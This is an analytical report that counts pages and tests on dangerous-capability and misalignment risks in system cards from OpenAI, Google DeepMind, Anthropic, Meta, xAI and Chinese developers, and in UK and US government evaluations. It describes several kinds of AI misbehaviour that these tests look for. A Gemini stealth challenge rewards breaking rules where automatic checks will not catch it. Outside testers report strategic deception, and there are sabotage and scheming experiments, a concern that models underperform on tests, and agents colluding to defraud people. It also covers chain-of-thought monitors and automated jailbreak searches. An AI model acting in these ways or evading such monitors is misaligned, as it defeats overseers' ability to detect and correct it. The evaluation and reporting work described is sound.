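OpenAI also publishes system cards often. Free Systems lists nine OpenAI models from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about one every two months. Successive cards can share methods and sometimes tests, so adding up a year's pages would count some work several times.

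### Three equal sections in the GPT-5.6 card

The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives a page number for every section, so it allows a full count by the page rule.

| Material | Pages in the card | Number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical capabilities | 33–43 | 11 |
| Cyber capabilities | 44–54 | 11 |
| AI self-improvement capabilities | 55–65 | 11 |
| Misalignment, without monitorability | 15–20, 28–31, 66 and 68 | 12 |
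| Monitorability | 21–27 and 67 | 8 |
| Safeguards | 69–79 | At least 11 |

Persuasion has no row because the card has no section on it. The remaining 15 pages cover the introduction, training data, everyday safety, health, hallucinations and bias. These chapters take up many of the broader harms in the GPT-4 card, and nearly all of their content falls outside the six domains. One debatable page reports whether the models avoid overwriting a user's files and ask for confirmation before actions such as payments. Careless deletion is unprompted behaviour that harms the user, so a reader could reasonably count that page under misalignment, which would raise the total from 12 to 13.

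Misalignment takes up 38% of the pages on the compared domains if monitorability is counted as part of it, and each of the other three sections takes up 21%. If monitorability is left out, misalignment takes up 27% and the others 24% each. That lead is a single page, and counting the safeguards section would be enough to reverse the order.

That section deals mainly with misuse in biology and cybersecurity. About four of its 11 pages cover the evaluation of safety training and attempts to break the safeguards. The rest describe threat models, filters, account enforcement, access rules and security. The card does not divide the four pages of testing between biology and cybersecurity, so they belong in a shared safeguards column. Splitting them evenly would give each domain 13 pages, one more than misalignment, so misalignment's one-page lead without them means little.

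Page counts also don't measure effort. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do the same work, yet the section on automated red teaming takes up one page. The GPU figure is one of the few computing figures in any system card, but it covers safeguards as a whole and is not broken down by domain.

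The card's summary combines two domains in its first main point. It says that GPT-5.6 has stronger cyber abilities but falls short of the highest threshold, and that in coding tasks the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The second finding should be counted under misalignment, even though OpenAI placed it under cyber.

### Simulated deployment as a misalignment test

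Five of the 12 misalignment pages cover deployment simulation, OpenAI's term for testing a new model on conversations that people have already had with an earlier one. To test for disallowed content, OpenAI removes the earlier model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and labels the result with an automatic grader. It uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. In the alignment chapter, OpenAI applies the method to ChatGPT conversations and to work inside the company.

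This method improves on invented scenarios because its situations are real and occur roughly as often as they do in practice. They may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests. To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the forecast with the model's actual behaviour. For disallowed content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors in rare categories.

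The method is weak at detecting rare behaviour. This is a particular problem for misalignment, because the failures that matter most may occur once in many thousands of conversations or only in conditions that have not yet arisen. The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, but a more capable model may attract longer and riskier tasks.

In a count of evaluations, each of the two simulations for GPT-5.6 is one test, even though it covers many conversations. Four other tests outside monitorability have their own headings: two on metagaming, one by the UK AI Security Institute, and one by Apollo Research. This brings the total to six.

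### Misalignment and monitorability in the Astra card

The contents list of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card puts alignment on pages 20 to 42 and monitorability on pages 43 to 70. The next table compares these sections with the material on the same topics for GPT-5.6. A zero means only that the topic had no section of its own.

| Material | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and alignment training | 1 | 1 |
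| Obeying restrictions | 0 | 5 |
| Deceiving users | 0 | 2 |
| Conduct at work and towards other AI agents | 0 | 4 |
| Deployment simulation | 5 | 5 |
| Metagaming | 4 | 4 |
| Outside alignment tests | 2 | 2 |
| Misalignment, without monitorability | 12 | 23 |
| Monitorability | 8 | 28 |
| Misalignment, with monitorability | 20 | 51 |

All 11 extra pages outside monitorability come from three groups of tests that had no section of their own in July. These tests cover whether the model respects warnings and reviews of its actions, whether it is honest with users about failed work or broken tools, and how it behaves in simulated workplaces and around other agents. The number of tests with their own heading outside monitorability rose from six to 13. Some of this is new reporting of familiar concerns, since OpenAI had tested deception for years, but an increase in both pages and tests is better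 evidence of growth than an increase in either alone.

Apollo Research's test of Astra counts as zero pages under the page rule, because its section starts on page 43, the same page as the monitorability chapter. The test is still included in the total of 13.

OpenAI qualified these results six days after publication, writing in its change log that it had clarified which of the alignment tests it built after training. A model may do well on a test used in training, or on one that closely resembles the training tasks, because it learned those tasks, and still behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI also warned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", a limitation that more tests of the same kind would not fully remove.

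The count uses the contents list as it stood on 3 September. Later that month, OpenAI added new results for Astra on revised alignment tests and two appendices, one on the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and the other on a set of always-on agents. A count based on the current web version would include these additions and could count Astra's alignment tests twice.

The framework chapter starts on page 71. If it is as long as the framework chapter in GPT-5.6's card, which has at least 48 pages, the whole card has about 118 pages before the appendices. Misalignment would then make up about 19% of the card, or 43% if monitorability is included.

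Whether to include monitorability therefore matters more than any other decision in the count. OpenAI's recent models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. The company uses monitors to check this text and the model's actions so that people can step in if something goes wrong. Monitorability tests measure whether this oversight is reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

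The case for leaving these tests out is that most of them do not measure what a model tends to do. A model can be easy or hard to monitor whether or not it behaves well. The chapter's length also reflects OpenAI's reliance on one kind of safeguard, and a company that relied on a different one might write just as much about it in another chapter.

The case for including them is stronger. A jailbreak test of whether filters stop biological misuse counts towards biology, although it does not measure what the model knows about biology. By the same reasoning, a test of whether monitors catch misaligned behaviour counts towards misalignment. Anthropic's alignment chapters include similar tests, so leaving them out for OpenAI alone would distort a comparison between the two companies. The main total for Astra should therefore be 51 pages, with the narrower figure of 23 beside it. Both figures include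 more than propensity evaluations. Under the labelling rule for monitor tests, eight pages of the monitorability chapter are safeguard testing and 16 are capability testing.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which also came out in September 2026, has a 49-page alignment chapter, close to Astra's total on the broad measure. Excluding pages on sandbagging, evading safeguards and monitorability leaves 41 pages for Anthropic and 23 for OpenAI. OpenAI's misalignment pages were mostly about whether people could detect bad behaviour, while Anthropic's were mostly about how the model behaved.

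### How crossing a threshold changes the tests

While a model might still be below High, capability tests mainly serve to rule that level out. Once OpenAI treats the model as High, easier tests can no longer change the decision, and the remaining questions are whether the model has reached Critical and whether its safeguards are good enough for a High model. A threshold decision can therefore shift system card pages from capability tests to safeguard tests, and from easier capability tests to harder ones, even if OpenAI cares about the domain as much as before.

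Cyber testing in the summer of 2026 followed this whole sequence. GPT-5.6 was already rated High, so OpenAI tested whether it reached Critical. Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves, which ruled out Critical. The release then depended on safeguards. OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, partly because it had chosen to set them more cautiously, which also blocked some legitimate work.

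Less than a month later, the same kind of test gave a different answer for Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out Critical. A model can meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turns them into working exploits without human intervention.
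- It devises and carries out a new strategy for a complete attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI based the August conclusion on preliminary tests and expert judgement, without waiting for proof that Astra met the definition. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, isolated the model's test environments and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also planned tests with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations, and prepared recommended security controls for outside testers. The security requirements can make each test slower and more expensive.

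On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement and after more evaluations, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had put at that level. The safeguards had begun with the August result, when OpenAI had only been unable to rule that level out.

At the Critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development and internal use as well as before release. OpenAI was already tightening its controls after the Hugging Face break-in in July. For Astra, it added alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The cyber decision led directly to misalignment testing because a dangerous cyber ability matters more if the model might use it without being asked.

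This means the domains are not independent. The alignment and monitorability chapters grew by 31 pages between GPT-5.6 and Astra, counting the outside tests that had previously been in the framework chapter. Some of that growth may be a consequence of the cyber result, though the timing does not prove it, since the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's longer-term research on monitoring could also explain the extra pages. The added pages on misalignment do not show that OpenAI had become less worried about cyberattacks.

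Safeguard testing for cyber also became more prominent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may overstate the improvement because, according to OpenAI's Astra card, attackers designed the fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. As a partial check, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. The tests also excluded the filters and other protections that OpenAI uses in its products.

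Critical is the framework's highest level, so further capability tests cannot raise a cyber rating above it. They can still show whether a later model also meets the threshold and what defenders should prepare for. But the decision to release a model now depends much more on the safeguards.

### GPT-6.2 and the move to harder biology tests

The headings in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card, from November 2026, show which levels the company tested in each domain.

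| Domain | Rating of GPT-6.2 Astra | Tests for High | Tests for Critical | Additional informational tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber | Critical | No separate section | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | High | Yes | No separate section | Yes |

Cyber fits the expected pattern best. The tests for High no longer have their own section, and the remaining tests deal with Critical or provide background. Biology fits only partly. OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology since GPT-5, yet the card still reports tests for that level alongside harder ones. Easier tests can remain useful after that decision, for example to compare models or notice unexpected drops in performance. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on the High tests and improved a little overall on the Critical tests. He worries that models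 may recognise the tests or deliberately underperform, although the scores alone do not show either.

AI self-improvement is at an earlier stage, in which test results still determine whether a model is classified as High. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first released model to reach High in this domain. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, covered in the same system card, fell short on the same tests.

The safeguards section also changed. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its threat modelling as covering cybersecurity and biology. The GPT-6.2 card has a separate threat-modelling section for AI self-improvement, as one would expect when a domain crosses its first threshold. OpenAI also found in safeguard tests that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, so it adjusted the boundary at which they refuse high-risk requests.

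*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) places the card's biology material on pages 7 to 22. That is 16 pages, or 15 by the page rule if the cyber section starts on page 22. The GPT-5.6 card had 11. The early position fits the card's new order, in which the framework assessment is chapter 2 and alignment and monitorability together form chapter 4. The framework assessment came last of the three in the Astra card, and moving it forward makes it more visible without adding any testing.

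Part of the increase in biology pages probably comes from new tests. Turner quotes the card's descriptions of four:

- **Bio-Probe** tests whether a model can predict which research hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not simply recall the answers.
- **EUREKA-Bench** has the model develop new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. It scores accuracy and novelty separately.
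- **Simulated laboratory work**, in a test by Sequitur Research, covers a project that would take several weeks in reality. The model plans experiments, operates instruments and recovers from mistakes, using harmless organisms as stand-ins.
- **Expert red teaming** brought in two specialists in pandemic science to see whether a version of the model without safeguards would come up with new biological threats in response to open-ended prompts. They found it weak at this.

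OpenAI describes the first three tests as exploratory, and it has not yet set a threshold for concern on the laboratory test. These tests broaden the evidence about biology but influence the rating less than tests with a threshold. The expert exercise addressed a central concern about novel threats, but the passage on it is short because OpenAI withheld specific findings that could be dangerous and published only the overall verdict.

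The card describes EUREKA-Bench as measuring a model's "propensity" to develop strong and original methods. But testers ask the model to develop such methods and score how well it succeeds, so EUREKA-Bench is a capability evaluation by the definitions used for the other cards. The first three tests each count as one evaluation. The expert exercise counts as a fourth if a published verdict qualifies as a result, which seems reasonable provided the table marks the exercise as red teaming.

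The GPT-6.2 card has three groups of tests for biology and two each for cyber and self-improvement. OpenAI therefore tested biology at a wider variety of levels, but these counts don't rank the domains by length, since one group can contain a single short benchmark or several long exercises. The equal split of July 2026 can't be used to estimate the split in November, because by then biology had gained four or five pages, cyber no longer had a section for tests at the lower threshold, and self-improvement had only just crossed its first threshold. If OpenAI treats self-improvement as it has treated biology, later cards will add tests for Critical and keep some of the tests for High.

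## Counting the reports of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

The page rule suits long cards with detailed contents lists, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Other developers write less, or spread their results over several documents. In 2025, xAI reported its tests for severe risks in about three pages, Meta named none of its tests, and three leading Chinese developers published almost nothing on these risks. Google DeepMind's reporting has changed most, from nine pages on the compared domains for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 to at least 64 for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The Argon report has more pages on persuasion than on either cyber or CBRN.

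### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published tests for dangerous abilities before it had a safety framework. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., March 2024) tested Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning. None of these areas was biological or chemical. This count places self-proliferation under autonomy. Self-reasoning, a model's ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, fits best under misalignment with a "capability" label. The paper needs its own row because it was research rather than a release report.

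The table below covers three later models. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table. The other figures come from two Google DeepMind documents, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the contents list of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A plus sign separates Google's own tests from those of outside testers.

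| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro, pages | Gemini 3 Pro, pages | Gemini 4 Argon, pages | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tests | Gemini 3 Pro, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical (whole CBRN section) | 2 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 5 + 1 |
| Cyber | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 + 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasion | Not mentioned | 3 | 15 | Not mentioned | 2 + 1 |
| Misalignment | 2 | 3 | At least 3 | 2 | 3 + 3 |
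| Autonomy or misalignment, not specified | None | None | 22 | None | None |

Google's own cyber tests fell from four to two between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but they became harder. Google retired three sets of hacking challenges because they added little to its "key skills" benchmark, which covers reconnaissance, building tools, using them and staying hidden. It added a second set of 13 challenges that simulate complete attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the "key skills" benchmark, up from 6 for Gemini 2.5 models, but it completed none of the new ones from start to finish.

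Each report has one autonomy test, but it takes many hours to run. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that take a person several hours each. It ran each task 24 times with a two-hour limit per run, for a total of up to 240 hours of agent time. Anthropic's total for Claude Opus 4 counted six research tasks separately, so a fair comparison for autonomy would count Google's five tasks separately too.

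Counting tasks instead of suites makes an even bigger difference for misalignment. Google's two main suites measure stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking rules if it figures out when an automatic check will catch it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges. Counted separately, these are 15 tests instead of two. Another passage in the same report lists five stealth challenges, which would bring the total to 16.

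Both suites measure what a model can do. The evidence on what Gemini 3 Pro tends to do came from outside testers, who found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users but thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. This reasoning would not apply to a model that did well on both suites.

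Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. Google reported this under machine learning research, but the table lists it under misalignment because the testers scored sabotage. Autonomy is therefore the only domain with no outside test.

The Gemini 3 Pro total does not include a randomised biology trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded it. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro, although Google used the preliminary results in its assessment of the newer model. Several companies could report the same trial, so it should count once, under the models that participants used.

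#### Which thresholds Google reported as reached

Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels to warn that a model may be approaching one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both crossed the alert threshold for cyber but did not reach a critical level in any domain. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro also crossed the cyber alert threshold in February 2026 but stayed below the critical level.

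For CBRN, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, reached the alert threshold. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro later fell below the alert threshold, but Google assessed it under the third version of its framework, which gives more weight to expected real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro's scores rose on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, and did not change significantly on a virology test, so its improved status is not evidence that it was less capable.

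In April 2026, Google added another kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls for assessment and proportionate safeguards at this level, where a risk is significant but not yet critical. The Argon report has separate assessments against these levels for CBRN and loss of control. They take up only five pages, so they account for little of the report's growth.

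#### The Argon report

Persuasion has 15 pages in the Argon report, 11 of which assess the model against the critical level for harmful manipulation. It has one or two pages in Anthropic's 2026 cards and no section in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. Google's separate chapter on misuse safeguards has two pages each on cyber and CBRN, one on how well the safeguards cover misuse and one on how well they resist attack. Adding those pages brings CBRN to 14 and cyber to 9, which doesn't change the ranking of domains by page count.

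The chapter on loss of control has at least 30 pages. Five cover AI research, which counts as autonomy, and at least three are an alignment assessment. The other 22 have headings that could fit either domain. Autonomy therefore has between 5 and 27 pages, and misalignment has at least 3, or at least 25 if all 22 belong to it. Persuasion has more pages than CBRN or cyber, but the page count can't show whether it has more than autonomy or misalignment.

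### Meta and xAI

Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 mentions chemical and biological testing but gives no details. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the card's cyber passage covers automated attacks, finding and exploiting security flaws, and automating harmful workflows, without figures. The card does not mention autonomy or misalignment. Under the counting rule, Llama 4 has no distinct evaluations in any domain, even though Meta clearly did some testing.

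Meta's report on Muse Spark, published a year later, has scorecards, confidence intervals, appendices and a log of changes, as well as sections on the model's behaviour and on content safety. Samadi calls it the most expansive single document in a group that includes the Claude 4 card. Meta presents the report as the evidence behind its decision to launch the model. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the chemical and biological risk to a level acceptable for use in the Meta AI app.

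The report separates risks before safeguards from risks after them, which helps with classification. Results from before safeguards are capability evaluations, and results from after them are safeguard tests. If Meta ran one set of questions at both stages, the set counts once in each column. Samadi warns that so much detail can make readers confident before they understand the tests' limits, including the possibility that the model recognised it was being tested.

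xAI took a cheaper route with Grok 4. Most of the tests that the institute lists are public benchmarks, which other developers can also run:

| Domain | Tests reported for Grok 4 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | WMDP Bio, BioLP-Bench, Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 3 |
| Chemical | WMDP Chem | 1 |
| Cyber | WMDP Cyber, Cybench | 2 |
| Autonomy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 1 |
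| Misalignment | MASK, a sycophancy test | 2 |

The three WMDP tests use multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A developer can run them automatically in a short time, but a high score shows only that a model knows relevant facts, not that it could guide someone through an attack. Google likewise treats its own multiple-choice tests as indirect signals. Cybench is more demanding because it requires the model to take actions.

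xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) uses the two risk categories of xAI's framework, but the evidence on propensities is narrow. It consists of MASK, the honesty test, and a test of whether the model tells users what they want to hear. Neither shows whether Grok 4 would sabotage work, evade oversight or cheat on a task when it had the chance.

Even so, the Grok 4 card has named tests in five of the six domains. OpenAI's much longer GPT-5.6 card has them in only four, if its combined biological and chemical section counts as biology alone. A developer can raise its count of domains covered by running one quick benchmark in each.

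### Chinese developers and the Shanghai study

The institute's November 2025 table includes three Chinese models: DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. For R1 and Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of tests for biological or chemical risk, cyber, AI research or misalignment. Z.ai said it ran its final safety evaluations on the released version, but the table lists no tests by name. Free Systems includes later cards for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from August 2026. A card can consist entirely of performance benchmarks, so its existence is not evidence of testing for severe risks.

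The most detailed Chinese report from this period came from a research institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) compared 18 models, eight from DeepSeek and Alibaba and the rest from American and French companies. It is a third-party study of models that were already available, so no developer's decision to launch depended on it. It groups risks into seven areas, and this grouping differs from that of every framework covered so far.

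| Area in the Shanghai report | Pages | Experiments | Domain in this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 17 | 2 | Cyber |
| Biological and chemical risks | 15 | 3 | Biological (2), chemical (1) |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 9 | 1 | Persuasion |
| Strategic deception and scheming | 10 | 2 | Misalignment |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | 10 | 1 | Misalignment |
| Self-replication | 10 | 1 | Autonomy |
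| Collusion | 8 | 1 | Outside the six |

The heading "uncontrolled AI research and development" suggests autonomy, but the laboratory describes the experiment as looking for models that appear to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing a different aim, which is misalignment. Classifying by behaviour gives misalignment 20 pages and autonomy 10, while classifying by heading reverses those totals.

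In the collusion experiment, several AI agents work together to defraud people on a simulated social platform. No single model's ability or tendency accounts for the result, and the laboratory gave the experiment no risk rating. In the other experiments it rated models green, yellow or red, and none reached red. Every model was green for both cyber and uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models were yellow for self-replication or for deception and scheming. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models.

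These results should not fill the gaps for DeepSeek and Alibaba, because they show that someone tested the models, but not that the developers did or that anyone knew the results before release. The study should have its own row, with 11 experiments, because multiplying those by 18 models would make one report outweigh everything the developers published.

### What to enter for a missing domain

A gap in a report can have several causes, and only one of them justifies a zero.

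| What is known | Example | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran no test | Claude Sonnet 4.5, chemical | 0 |
| The developer tested but published no usable detail | Llama 4, biological and chemical | "Tested, unpublished" |
| The results are in another document | Gemini 2.5 Pro, detail on cyber and AI research | A count in the column for companion documents |
| Nothing | Grok 4, autonomy | "Not mentioned" |

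An entry can change over time. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke the company's public commitments. Google said it had tested the model, so at that point every domain was "tested, unpublished". A card followed, and a preview version in May left much of the detail to a later technical report. By November, the institute could point to nine pages in the card and seven in the technical report, three of them on cyber and four on AI research. A count therefore needs to state when it was made as well as the date of the model.

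Including the technical report would raise the page count for cyber from three to six and for AI research from two to six. CBRN and misalignment would stay at two each. Some of the extra pages may repeat results in the card.

Google's publishing schedule creates another kind of gap. A spokesperson told Fortune in 2025 that the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Google DeepMind's list of model cards has eight general-purpose Gemini models dated between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. In July 2026, the company's frontier safety page still listed only one full report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

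If a later model card relies on an earlier report, its entry should be "reported elsewhere", with no pages copied across, because copying them would count the same testing more than once. The entry should also record which model Google tested, since a later or specially trained version may behave differently.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. GPT-4.1 should be listed among releases without reports and left out of the averages.

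### Weighting the developers

An industry-wide figure requires deciding how much weight to give each developer. The institute's November 2025 table can be used to test this choice because it gives page ranges for four developers. The risk domains take up 102 pages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 26 for GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 3 for Grok 4. For Sonnet 4.5, the ranges include 11 pages on biology and 12 on autonomy, which are better figures to use than the proportional estimate made earlier for that card. The ranges omit the card's nine pages on reward hacking and honesty.

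The first column of percentages below is based on all four developers' pages combined. The second is the average of each developer's own percentages, so all four count equally. Grok 4's tests share pages, so its page counts are estimates: half a page on biology and chemistry, one on cyber, one on misalignment and half on persuasion.

| Domain | Weighted by pages | Developers weighted equally | Equal weights, without Anthropic | Developers naming a test, out of eight |
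|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | 13% | 16% | 18% | 4 |
| Cyber | 19% | 28% | 32% | 4 |
| Autonomy | 16% | 16% | 18% | 3 |
| Persuasion | Under 1% | 4% | 6% | 1 |
| Misalignment | 53% | 36% | 26% | 4 |

In late 2025, misalignment took up more than half of the published pages, mostly because Anthropic wrote 73% of them. Weighting developers equally lowers misalignment's share to 36%, and excluding Anthropic makes cyber the largest domain. The page totals therefore did not represent the typical developer.

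Equal weighting also distorts the results, because one page in the Grok 4 card counts as much as 34 in the Sonnet 4.5 card. Moving half a page of Grok 4 from misalignment to cyber would shift the industry figures by four percentage points. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, which has three pages on persuasion, raises that domain from 4% to 10%. Differences of four to six percentage points are therefore not very meaningful.

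Neither method can include Meta or the three Chinese developers, because they have no countable pages and so no percentages to average. The last column includes them and shows that even in the best-covered domains, only half of the eight developers named a test. That column should appear beside any industry-wide percentage.

The choice of weights mattered much less by 2026 for the three developers with the longest reports. This comparison covers the cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 and the report on Gemini 4 Argon, excluding OpenAI's and Google's shared safeguards chapters. Autonomy and misalignment, which are combined because of Google's headings, take up 58% of the pages when weighted by length and 57% when the developers count equally. Biological and chemical risks take up 19% and persuasion 8% under either weighting, while cyber takes up 15% or 16%. Almost all of the persuasion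 pages are Google's, so the 8% mostly reflects one company's reporting.

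## Counting government tests

Most published government testing of frontier models comes from two institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it took a third name in autumn 2026.

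Of the institutes' 15 publications on named models between November 2024 and October 2026, 12 cover cyber, three biology, three misalignment and two autonomy. None has a chemical or persuasion test. Developers' cards contain more government tests, mostly on misalignment, so counting only the institutes' own publications exaggerates cyber's lead.

### Fifteen publications on named models

The table draws mainly on UK AISI's *Blog* and on NIST's list of CAISI's publications. It leaves out methods papers and studies that pool many models. The timing column shows when the institute ran the test, which can be well before it published the results.

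| Published | Model | Institute | Timing of the test | Domains | Form and approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | Before release | Biological, cyber, autonomy | Report, at least 46 pages |
| 18 Dec 2024 | o1 | Both | Before release | Biological, cyber, autonomy | Report, at least 34 pages |
| 30 Sep 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | US | After release | Cyber | Report, at least seven sections |
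| 26 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | UK | Before release for Opus 4.5 | Misalignment | Web post |
| 12 Dec 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | US | After release | Cyber | Web page, 500 words |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK | Not stated | Cyber | Web post, 1,000 words |
| About 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | UK | Not stated | Cyber | Web post |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US | After release | Cyber | Web page, 1,300 words |
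| 13 May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | UK | Not stated | Cyber | Web post |
| Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US | After release | Cyber, biological | Report, 21 pages |
| Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK | After release | Cyber | Web post |
| 23 Jul 2026 | Kimi K3 | Both | After launch, before the weights were public | Cyber | Web page, 900 words |
| 17 Sep 2026 | GLM-5.3 | US | After release | Cyber | Web page |
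| 28 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK | Not stated | Misalignment | Web post |
| 23 Oct 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | UK | After release | Misalignment | Web post |

Only three of the 15 clearly include pre-release testing. Even those results were published too late to help people decide whether to use the model at launch. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet report came out 28 days after the model, and the o1 report came out 13 days after.

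Dates also need checking. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July on its cover but gives the developer's market value as of 17 July, so the public version must have been completed at least nine days after the cover date.

UK AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, well before the first entry. In May 2024 it published results on models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities and on their safeguards. It did not name the models, so these tests can't be included in a table organized by model. They matter for the institute's history because they include chemical testing, which none of the later entries does.

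### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes first published joint results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The testing was only loosely joint. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and published only the American results for biology.

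A month later, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1 in three domains: biology, cyber, and software and AI development (counted here as autonomy). The main scores come from the institutes' summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Figures in brackets are for the best of the other models the institutes tested for comparison.

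| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK cyber challenges, apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US AI development tasks | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |

On the American cyber challenges, o1 beat the next-best model by ten percentage points, but it trailed another model by ten points on the British ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet trailed on the American challenges and led on the British ones. A count should therefore include two cyber evaluations for each report, because the institutes used different tasks and reached different conclusions about how the model compared with its rivals.

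A count of system cards can also miss a lot, as the o1 report shows. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests in one sentence and adds that they are "not included in this report". The institutes' own report has 33 pages before its references.

### British cyber tests and their by-products

Cyber testing is the best documented part of UK AISI's work. The institute has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, first with questions in a chat window, then with capture-the-flag challenges, and later with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks in many steps.

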